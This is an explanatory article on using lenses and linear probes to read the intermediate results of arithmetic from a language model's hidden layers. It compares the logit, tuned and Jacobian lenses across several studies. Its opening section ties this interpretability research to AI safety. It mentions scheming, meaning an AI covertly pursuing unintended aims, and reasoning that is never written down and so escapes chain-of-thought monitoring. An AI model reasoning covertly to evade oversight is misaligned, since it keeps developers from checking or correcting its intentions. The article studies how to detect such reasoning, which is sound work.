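# Reading a language model's mental arithmetic from its intermediate layers before the answer is written

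## What does it mean to read a sum out of a model before it answers?

Large language models write text one small piece, or token, at a time, and a capable one can solve some arithmetic problems in a single token. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it writes 49 next, without any written working. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) call this "mental math" in *All for One*. The calculation happens in the model's hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers that it computes internally and doesn't print. Researchers have developed tools called lenses that translate hidden states into words and numerals. Using a lens, they have reported seeing the intermediate results 21 and 42, and the answer 49, before the model had written anything. How much we can learn from such a report depends on where in the model they looked, which number they were looking for, and what they take its appearance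 to prove.

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this chain of thought for errors or signs of bad intent. They can't check reasoning that the model never writes down. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* treats this opaque reasoning as a key risk factor for scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) and uses skill at maths without written working as a proxy for the ability to reason this way. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), standard models can take only so many steps in sequence between one written token and the next, so for now they still have to write out their reasoning on complex tasks, though larger models manage more of it unwritten. Some groups are also building models designed to reason in vectors, and *Does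 Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) warns that nobody can directly inspect the reasoning trace of these models.

### How a model gets from a prompt to the next token

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which are common words, word fragments, punctuation marks and numerals. Software called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. The prompt above has about twelve tokens, from "calc" to "=".

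At every position a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as an embedding, which encodes little more than which token stands at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and every layer adds something to it:

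$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The term $a_{\ell,t}$ comes from attention, which copies information from other positions, and $m_{\ell,t}$ comes from a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the running total of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing itself. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

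Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the closing bracket can contain information from "4", "+" and "17" but not from the "* 2 + 7" that follows.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has added correctly, "49" has the highest probability. One run from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

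In the example, the "=" is the answer position, because its final-layer output is the first token of the answer. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. After "=", it would predict the token that most often follows an equals sign, regardless of the sum. Everything specific to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 therefore has to reach the answer position through the layers. In a model with 32 layers, the twelve tokens give a researcher 384 cells to examine, where a cell is a pair of one layer and one position.

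### Numbers are tokens too

Models read and write numerals as tokens, as they do words, but they differ in how they split them. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, so 137 is a single token. Qwen models, PaLM and the early Llama versions split it into 1, 3 and 7, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). A tokenizer that builds its vocabulary from frequent strings may have a token for 710 but none for 711, an example from *Tokenization counts* (2024). *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7.

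The split changes the task. A model with a token for 49 needs the whole answer by the end of one forward pass. A model that writes digit by digit needs only the 4, and can leave the 9 to the next pass, a contrast that the researchers draw in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) between Gemma 2, which uses single digits, and models with multi-digit tokens. (Even the 4 takes some care, since a carry from the units column could have made it a 5.)

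### Two meanings of "before"

"Before the answer" can mean at an earlier layer of the answer position. The researcher reads the vector at the "=" partway up the stack, before the last layers have processed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, reports finding the 21, 42 and 49 this way. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum and tracked the three numbers across layers at the final token. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking first, then 42, and 49 only in the last few layers.

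It can also mean an earlier token position. By the closing bracket the model has received 4 + 17, so 21 could already exist there, and 42 could exist at the "2". If they did, the model would be working through the sum as it goes along, much as a person does who adds while listening. (The order here is the order of the text. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so an earlier position in the prompt isn't an earlier moment.)

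These are separate empirical questions, and there is decent evidence on the one about positions for simple sums. Mamidanna and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on problems of the form A + B + C. After fifteen layers, they replaced the vector at each position with an average of the vectors from many other problems that had the same token in the same place. The vector at "17" could then reflect that it was a 17 inside a three-term sum, but nothing about the other two numbers. For the next two layers, they let only the last position receive information from the others. They blocked that access again for all remaining layers, so the last position had to complete the calculation without further input from the others. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the intact model got right.

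So Llama-3-8B doesn't need a partial sum at the earlier positions, though one might still form there in the intact model. The result is also limited, because the same cut-down model got almost no two-number sums right when the researchers turned them into word problems about cookies. Still, for a bare sum, I think the "=" is a more promising place to read the sum than the closing bracket.

Researchers can also read hidden states from much earlier, at the start of a long written chain of thought. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu et al. (2026) found that these states carry a coarse signal of the final answer. Xu et al. attribute this signal to pattern-matching rather than a precise plan. On tasks that combine several steps, it rises sharply only at the end.

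### Which number to look for

The most obvious number to look for is the final answer, 49. If the model answers correctly, 49 must be the top-ranked output after the last layer, so we learn nothing new by finding it there. The only open question is the earliest layer at which it can be found.

The output doesn't guarantee that an intermediate value such as 21 or 42 is present inside the model, because the model never writes either number. A correct answer doesn't require them either. A model could multiply out the bracket and add 8, 34 and 7 to get 49 without forming 21. A lens that shows 21 therefore gives some information about how the model reached its answer, whereas a lens that shows 49 near the final layer mostly repeats the output.

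The result of a sum is harder still to read when the model does the sum while writing something else. Suppose the model is told to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. There is no answer position, because the next token is always the next piece of the sentence, and 49 appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian-lens researchers ran a similar copying task with 3² − 2 as the silent sum. At a fragment of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

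### Present, readable and used

Suppose a lens does show 21 at the "=". Three different claims are now within reach, and people often slide from one to another.

One claim is that the sum is present in the hidden state. This claim means little without a limit on the decoder. Once attention has brought 4 and 17 to the answer position, the vector there determines their sum, so a powerful enough decoder could produce 21 by doing the addition itself. Researchers therefore usually ask whether a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on hidden states, can recover the quantity. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained linear probes on GPT-2's embeddings of numbers below 1,000. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the probes scored 99.9 for the last digit and 99.4 for odd or even, but −3.5 for the remainder after division by 3. The token determines all three properties,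 but a linear probe can't recover the remainder.

A stronger claim is that the number can be read through a lens. A probe learns from labelled examples where to find a chosen quantity, whereas a lens translates the hidden state into the model's own vocabulary without being trained to find that quantity. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the simplest version, the logit lens, shows which token the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens and its predecessors work mainly on single tokens. A model that splits numbers into digits has no single token for 21, so a lens can easily miss the number even when it is present.

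The most important claim for safety is that the model uses the number, meaning that a different number in its place would have led to a different answer. Reading the number out cannot establish this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the Jacobian lens to the Olmo 3 models, states explicitly that its readouts are not evidence of causal use. Testing for use requires altering the hidden state and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Arithmetic suits such tests well. As Darade and Thorat (2026) point out in *Represented Is Not Computed*, a sum is precise enough to define a candidate algorithm, while the relations in language or vision tasks rarely are.

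The information a lens can read from a model sometimes differs from the information the model uses. The Jacobian-lens researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked the model to name the language or to continue the text. When they replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also found a case where the model used information that the lens didn't show. When the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right column, which requires some record of the character count, but no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the count directly.

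Both kinds of mismatch also occur in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a further experiment that split Sonnet 4.5's hidden states during this sum into a few lens directions, each tied to one token, and a remainder that the lens could not name. When the researchers replaced the direction for 21 with the one for 63, the model's top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. This is good evidence that the model used the 21 that the lens showed. The answer also depends on the 2, which never appeared under its own name, though a direction for "doubled" did. The lens showed a "seventeen", but swapping it for another number had essentially no effect on the answer. Sonnet 4.5 must still have used the 17, because the correct answer of 49 depends on it, and presumably it worked from a part of the vector that the lens did not display.

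## How does a lens turn a hidden state into a number?

A lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens. A logit is a token's score before softmax.

### The logit lens, step by step

For a vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, with unembedding matrix $W_U$, the logit lens is

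$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

In a toy model, the residual stream has three entries and the vocabulary has four tokens: 17, 21, 42 and 49. At an intermediate layer, the vector at the "=" is (7, 5, 1).

We first normalise the vector. Many models divide it by the root mean square of its entries, which here is √((49 + 25 + 1)/3) = 5, so it becomes (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). (Real models also rescale each entry by a learned factor, which I leave out.) To score a token, we multiply its row of the unembedding matrix entry by entry with this vector and add up the products. The row for 42 is (1, 1, 0), so its score is 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and we sort the tokens by probability.

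| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | (2, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 45% | 1 |
| 42 | (1, 1, 0) | 2.4 | 30% | 2 |
| 21 | (0, 2, 0) | 2.0 | 20% | 3 |
| 49 | (0, 0, 2) | 0.4 | 4% | 4 |

So the logit lens reads this state as 17. In the largest GPT-2, the hidden state has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, but the arithmetic is the same. Repeating it for every layer and token position gives a grid of tokens that shows how the model's guess develops.

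In GPT-2's grids, nostalgebraist saw nonsense or crude guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, in the early layers and better guesses in later ones. After "GPT-3, an aut", some intermediate layers predicted "oreceptor" before later layers predicted "oregressive".

As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would then show gibberish. Such rotations are less likely because each layer adds to the existing vector, so information tends to stay in the same coordinates unless there is a reason to move it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

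These are only tendencies, and in some models they are too weak for the logit lens to work. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly released models.

### Adding a map for each layer

The natural repair is to translate the early vector into final-layer coordinates before unembedding it. The tuned lens does this with a matrix and a constant vector for each layer:

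$$T_\ell(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell$$

According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, training adjusts each map to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Training needs no labels because the model's own predictions are the target.

The Jacobian lens also has one matrix per layer, but nobody trains it to predict anything. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic start from a question about small changes. If we nudged the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, how would the final-layer vectors move, at that position and at every later position $t'$? For a very small nudge, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the answer. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the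 change in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit of change in entry $j$ of the early one:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\partial\,(h_{\text{final},t'})_i}{\partial\,(h_{\ell,t})_j}$$

The researchers average $D$ over many prompts, over every position $t$ in them, and over every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The average, $J_\ell = \mathbb{E}[D]$, is the map for layer $\ell$, and the lens applies it before unembedding:

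$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data. For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

Suppose that, in the toy model, the remaining layers on average swap the first two entries of the vector. Then $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (5, 7, 1), which normalises to (1.0, 1.4, 0.2). The score for 21 rises to 2.8 and the score for 17 falls to 2.0, so the hidden state that the logit lens read as 17 now reads as 21. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. *JLence*, an informal reproduction on GitHub, checked this on four models and found a difference of exactly zero between the two lenses.

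The computation takes one backward pass through the model for every entry of the vector, on every prompt, but it needs few prompts. On Sonnet 4.5, ten were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, describes fitting the lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 GPUs.

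### Why a trained map skips the working

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. On one prompt, the model had to get from a planet to its colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. A lens like this is of little use for finding an intermediate result, such as the 21 in a calculation whose answer is 49.

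They attribute this to the training objective, which is correlational rather than causal. The *Review* argues more fully that a regression is trained to predict the final state from the current one, so it learns whatever usually follows from the current contents, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the current state, which is too small to switch any later computation on or off, so its readout should be closer to what the state contains now.

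A regression and an average Jacobian can differ even for a single number. Suppose a later layer's output rises steeply but smoothly from 0 to 1 as an entry $x$ passes 0.5, and $x$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1. A regression of the output on $x$ finds a slope of about 1, which reflects the later layer's step. The average Jacobian misses the step and is about 0, because the derivative is about 0 at both of the values $x$ usually takes.

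But this depends on how $x$ is distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the average Jacobian exactly equals the slope of the least-squares regression. In the example, a bell-shaped $x$ would sometimes land on the steep part, where the large derivatives would raise the average derivative to the regression slope. So the reviewer's argument doesn't hold in general.

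It may still hold for language models. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. But they raise a different problem, that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. In their analysis, averaging best preserves a direction in the hidden state if a small change along it has a large effect that is similar at successive later positions and in different contexts.

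I think "current contents" therefore overstates what the J-lens reports. The lens is better at detecting contents that affect the output in much the same way wherever they occur. If the effect of a 21 depends heavily on whether the model is about to double it or add 7, some of that effect could cancel out in the average.

The tuned lens also has a simpler defect. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of the lens's difference from the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. That constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about a particular sum.

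### How the lenses compare

For a quantitative comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model should form a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-step facts, word associations, translation, order of operations, rhyme and misspellings. For each prompt they chose one position and checked whether the concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They repeated this for several values of $k$ and combined the results into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

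The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

The gap between the lenses also depends on depth. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage, and none of the lenses gave meaningful readouts below about 33. From roughly 38 to 58, the J-lens began to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. The logit lens caught up from 62 to 92, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next token. On the silent 3² − 2 task, both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "nine" and "seven". The only extra words from the J-lens were "arithmetic" and "math", in earlier layers. The choice between these two lenses may therefore matter little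 for numbers that form in late layers.

The ranking reverses when we compare how well the lenses predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens is worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the model's intermediate working rather than its output.

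The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, so outside attempts to replicate them matter more. The reviewer repeated the comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B with new prompts. The translation and misspelling results replicated, but the rhyme and arithmetic results did not, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities.

*JLence* covers smaller models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma-2 at 2 and 9 billion. For the Qwen models, it reports how often each lens's top token matched the model's own next token. At 1.5B, the logit lens matched at least as often as the J-lens in the middle layers. At 7B, it matched less often, with a rate of 2.7% at layer 19 compared with 10.7% for the J-lens.

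The J-lens may still be useful on small models despite this result, because agreement with the output is the test on which Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens did worst. *JLence* also tracked the rank of "Paris" on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 1.5B model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 2 and 4 at layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it between 173 and 7,962 in the middle of the network. The J-lens found "Paris" earlier than the logit lens did in all four models. But this is a single prompt, and "Paris" is its answer, so the result is weak evidence about how well the J-lens reads intermediate values.

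Studies also disagree somewhat about where the J-lens gets its advantage. The *Review* attributes most of its gain over the logit lens in Anthropic's tests to counting effects on later tokens, since versions restricted to the present token were only mildly better than the logit lens. Yan and colleagues tested similar restrictions on Qwen3-8B, counting the cells in which an intermediate concept reached the top ten. The full J-lens averaged 18.7 cells per prompt. Keeping only present-token effects lowered this to 17.1, and removing them lowered it to 15.0, so present-token effects contributed more, at least on that model. The best result, 22.1, came from keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects.

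A lens that is better for reading a hidden state can be worse for changing the output. *MicroLens* (2026) tried to push a model's answer towards another country's capital by adding a lens direction at the last token. The logit-lens direction worked for 90% of the 79 items from layer 7, while the J-lens direction reached that rate only from layer 28. However, the J-lens direction worked better for swapping one fact for another inside the model.

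How well each lens works also depends on the model's architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that run the same layers repeatedly. In one, the J-lens gave 0.54 probability to a concept the model was avoiding naming, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens also showed the right word, though weakly.

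### What all three lenses assume

These lenses all assume that the concept has a token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues saw "blackmail" appear only as "black", and the J-lens's success rate fell sharply as the number of tokens in the hidden word grew. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism or something else. In models that write numbers digit by digit, 21 has no token of its own either, although the reviewer thinks such models probably still have a direction for a number like twenty-two.

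Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy called the template lens. They had Claude write short passages that end just before a given word, then averaged the model's hidden states at those endpoints. The average, once centred and rescaled, gives a direction for the whole word, however many tokens it has. The method found multi-token concepts about as well as single-token ones, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Researchers also have to choose the vocabulary in advance, which is easier for numbers up to 1,000 than for ideas in general.

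The lenses also all assume that a linear map can stand in for the remaining layers. For the logit lens, this map is the identity. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the tuned lens therefore misses information that favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. For the J-lens, Yan and colleagues measured the approximation error on Qwen3-8B and found that it grew with distance from the output. That could explain why early readouts are so noisy, although early layers may instead contain little worth reading.

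Finally, each lens applies the same map in every context. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that a model's true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position. A J-lens is fitted on general text, most of which presumably contains no mental arithmetic. If a model handles numbers differently when it calculates, a map averaged over that text might be inaccurate for arithmetic.

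### What counts as finding the number

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary for every cell, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether 21 counts as present. In the toy example, the logit lens ranks 21 third, with 20% probability. That counts as a hit if 21 only has to be in the top three, but not if it has to be first.

| Scoring rule | What it records | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 in any cell | Whether the target ranks first at any layer and position | Gurnee and colleagues, silent sums during copying |
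| Top-k at one position | Whether the target is among the first k tokens at any layer | Gurnee and colleagues, the six prompt sets |
| Rank | The target's place in the full vocabulary | *JLence*, the "Paris" prompt |
| Probability | The target's share after softmax | *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* |
| Number of cells | How many cells have the target in the top ten | Yan and colleagues |
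| Precision | The share of top-ranked number tokens that are correct | Gurnee and colleagues, silent counting of line widths |

The any-cell rule is lenient because the target only has to come first once. With twelve tokens and 32 layers, it has 384 chances to do so. Fixing the position in advance reduces this to 32, and fixing the layer as well reduces it to one.

The reviewer averaged the ranks using the harmonic mean, which can make the results look better than an ordinary mean would because a few very good ranks strongly affect it. If a number ranks 1st on one problem and 1,000th on another, the ordinary mean is 500.5 and the harmonic mean is about 2. J-lens probabilities are a softmax over the lens's scores, so a figure of 0.54 doesn't mean that the model had a 54% chance of writing the word next.

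Researchers also have to decide which tokens and layers to score. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies models that give in to a majority's wrong answer, scores a name by the best rank among the first tokens of its main words. It leaves out the last layer, where every lens shows the model's output. The first-token rule is reasonable for names but risky for numbers, because in a model that writes digit by digit, the first token of 137 is "1", which is also the first token of 12, 18 and every other number from 100 to 199. Even with whole-number tokens, researchers have to decide whether "nine" counts as 9, preferably before looking at the readouts.

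## How early does the answer appear at the answer position?

For simple sums in openly released models, the logit lens usually doesn't rank the answer first until the last third of the layers, and often not until the last few.

### When the lens first shows the sum

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, 1,000 random additions of two three-digit numbers whose sum also had three digits. Each of these sums is a single token for the model, so one readout can contain the whole answer. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 314+225 = ", and the space after the equals sign was the answer position. For every problem, the logit lens first ranked the correct sum above all other tokens somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

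The paper gives two different layers for the peak. Its results section puts it at layer 30, with 45.4% of the problems, but its analysis section puts it at layer 28. Layer 30 is probably correct, since it comes with a percentage. In that case, nearly half of the sums first reached the top of the ranking just before the output.

Yan's formula for the lens leaves out the final normalisation. Dividing a vector by its root mean square multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But Llama's normalisation also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which can change the ranking. If Yan's code follows the formula, a standard logit lens might show the answer appearing at slightly different layers.

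Mamidanna and colleagues measured how often the correct answer was among the lens's top three tokens in the base version of the same model, Llama-3-8B. This rate became high at around layer 24, close to the earliest layer in Yan's results, as one would expect from a looser scoring rule.

In an older and larger model, the answer appeared in later layers when the numbers being added were larger. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave GPT-NeoX-20B prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". They used 500 small additions, with no number above 99, and 500 larger ones, with numbers up to 520, the highest number up to which the model's tokenizer has a single token for every number. For the small additions, the correct result appeared at layer 26 and settled at the top of the ranking around layers 32 to 34. For the larger ones, it appeared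 around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply only at layer 44, the last.

| Model | Layers | Sums | Scoring rule | When the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Two three-digit numbers | First layer with the answer at rank 1 | Layers 23 to 31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Short sums of numbers up to 100 | Share of problems with the answer in the top 3 | High from about layer 24 |
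| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Two numbers, all values up to 99 | Average rank of the answer | Emerges at layer 26, top at about 32 to 34 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Two numbers, all values up to 520 | Average rank and probability | Layers 35 to 40, with a jump at 44 |

Some papers call the first layer 0 and others call it 1, so a difference of one layer between two rows means little.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums, but a simpler explanation may be that it gets more of the hard ones wrong. It answered 97% of the small additions correctly and only 79% of the larger ones, and the averages include its wrong answers. When the model gets a sum wrong, the correct result may never reach the top of the ranking, so including these problems makes the answer seem to arrive later. Averaging only over the problems it got right would show how much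 of the delay remains.

In GPT-NeoX-20B, numerals also appear in the middle layers long before the sum does, so a numeral there isn't necessarily the answer. The researchers applied the lens twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, numerals received about 87% to 99% of the lens's probability on the larger additions. At least some of these were numbers from the prompt. The first operand (the first number being added) ranked top after attention in at least one layer on 49% of the problems, and the second did so on 45%.

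### Where the model does the sum

The answer appears late, perhaps because the model calculates it late, or because the model calculates it early but turns the result into a token late. Knowing when the numbers reach the answer position helps distinguish these explanations, since the calculation can't start there before they arrive.

Mamidanna and colleagues used a three-step search to find a cut-down version of Llama-3-8B that solved A + B + C almost as well as the intact model.

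They first looked for how long they could delay communication between positions. After $L$ layers, they replaced each position's vector with its average over similar problems, which erased anything it held about the other numbers:

$$\tilde{h}_{L,t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,h_{L,t}(x') \mid x'_t = x_t\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the actual prompt and $x'$ is another prompt of the same form, with the same token at position $t$. The researchers raised $L$ one layer at a time and measured faithfulness, the share of the intact model's correct answers that the altered model also gets right. Faithfulness stayed high up to $L = 15$ and collapsed at $L = 16$. The model can therefore do without any exchange of problem-specific information between positions for the first fifteen layers, but not for the first sixteen.

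Next, they let every position except the last attend only to itself and a marker at the start of the text. This did not reduce accuracy.

Finally, the researchers reduced the number of layers in which the last position could read from the others. Two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0), were enough.

The first fifteen layers still matter, though. When the researchers also ran each token through these layers by itself, so that its vector reflected neither the other numbers nor the form of the problem, faithfulness fell to zero. The early layers apparently encode that the prompt is a sum and that a given number is one of its terms, and the later calculation depends on this.

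A cut-down model shows only that a model could work this way, so Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the intact model. They blocked the last position's access to the other positions in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on every arithmetic task they tried, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. The intact model therefore depends on the same two layers as the cut-down one.

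The model needs only a few attention heads to move the information. Each layer has 32 heads, which copy information in parallel, so layers 15 and 16 have 64 in total. The researchers removed these heads one at a time, starting with the least important. With 59 removed, the model still got 95.5% of the A + B + C problems right. Of the five remaining heads, one attends to A, one to B and one to C.

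In Llama-3-8B, the numbers reach the answer position at layers 15 and 16, and the lens starts to show the answer reliably at about layer 24. The lens gave similar results on the intact and cut-down models, which suggests that both form the answer in much the same way. The calculation must happen in or after the two transfer layers, but the lens alone can't show whether it takes most of the next eight layers or only the first few.

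This division is less clear on other tasks and models. The same cut-down Llama-3-8B kept 85% of the intact model's correct answers on A + B and 71% on multiplication. On A − B + C it kept only 31%, but the intact model solved just 30% of those problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 98% of them, and its cut-down version kept 97% of its correct answers. Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, needed seven or eight layers of transfer and still kept only 62% and 65% of their correct additions.

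Baeumel and colleagues found a similar order of events in GPT-NeoX-20B. As the model processed one problem, they replaced an attention layer's output at the last position with its output from a problem that differed in one operand or in the operator. The effects suggest that layers 12 to 19 bring information from the prompt to that position. The result of a small addition doesn't begin to appear in the lens until layer 26.

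### Probes can read the sum before the lens does

A linear probe can detect the sum at an earlier layer than the logit lens can. Yan trained probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the same position as the lens, to pick the correct sum out of ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509. Accuracy was near chance up to about layer 8, rose slowly at first, then sharply around layer 16, and levelled off near 100% from layer 19. Layer 19 is four layers before the logit lens ranked the correct sum first on any problem. The sharp rise occurs around the layer where Mamidanna and colleagues found the numbers arriving at this position, although they used the base model and different sums.

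This task is easier than it sounds because all the sums from 500 to 509 begin with 50, so the probe only has to identify the last digit. When Yan trained separate probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits of ordinary three-digit sums, their accuracy became high and stable much later, after about layer 28. Yan interprets this as a later stage in which the model represents the individual digits of a result it has already formed. But there were only 1,000 examples for the digit probes, compared with 4,000 for each range of ten sums. A probe trained on fewer examples may fail at a layer where a better-trained one would succeed, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the delay.

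Other results in the paper also call for some caution. Yan reports in one section that a probe trained on the hundreds digit of additions transfers better to multiplication than to subtraction, but reports the reverse in a later section. Yan also acknowledges that neither probes nor the logit lens can show that the model uses the features they find.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods more directly. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, 10,000 problems, each asking for the sum of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, and they read the hidden state just before each digit. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so everything it had written before each reading was correct. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe and the logit lens could identify the correct next digit.

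Up to layer 23, both methods read the digit with near-chance accuracy. The probes, which are simple classifiers, passed 80% around layer 24. The logit lens still showed little until about six layers later, at layer 30, when its accuracy rose sharply to match that of the probes.

The logit lens can miss a digit that a probe can read from the same hidden state. Suppose the unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0, 0) for the token 4 and (0, 1, 0) for the token 7. At some layer, the hidden state is (3, 3, 1) when the next digit is 4 and (3, 3, −1) when it is 7. Both tokens score 3 in both cases, and normalisation doesn't break the tie, so the logit lens can't distinguish the two cases. A probe can, using the sign of the third entry. If a later layer uses the third entry to raise the first or the second, the logit lens starts to show the right digit, even though the earlier hidden state already contained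 that information.

Wen and colleagues say the gap proves that the digit exists in a form that isn't yet aligned with the vocabulary. That is a likely explanation, but the comparison isn't quite even, because only the probes learned from labelled answers. We also can't conclude much about lenses in general from the gap, because Wen and colleagues didn't test a tuned lens or a Jacobian lens. Each of these has a map for each layer that could, in principle, turn the third entry into a difference between the two scores.

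### When a probe succeeds too early

A probe may predict the answer from an early layer before the model has fully computed it, because the probe could be computing part of the answer itself from information about the problem in the hidden state.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer model, writes its answers to multiplication problems digit by digit. One researcher trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the digit the model would write. At layer 20, the probe was right 50.8% of the time and had the correct digit among its top three guesses 90% of the time. Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, noted that the layer-5 probe was about as confident, though he was fairly sure that the model had not yet done any active computation by then. He suspected that attention had already moved information about the problem into the answer position, well before the MLPs did anything with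 it.

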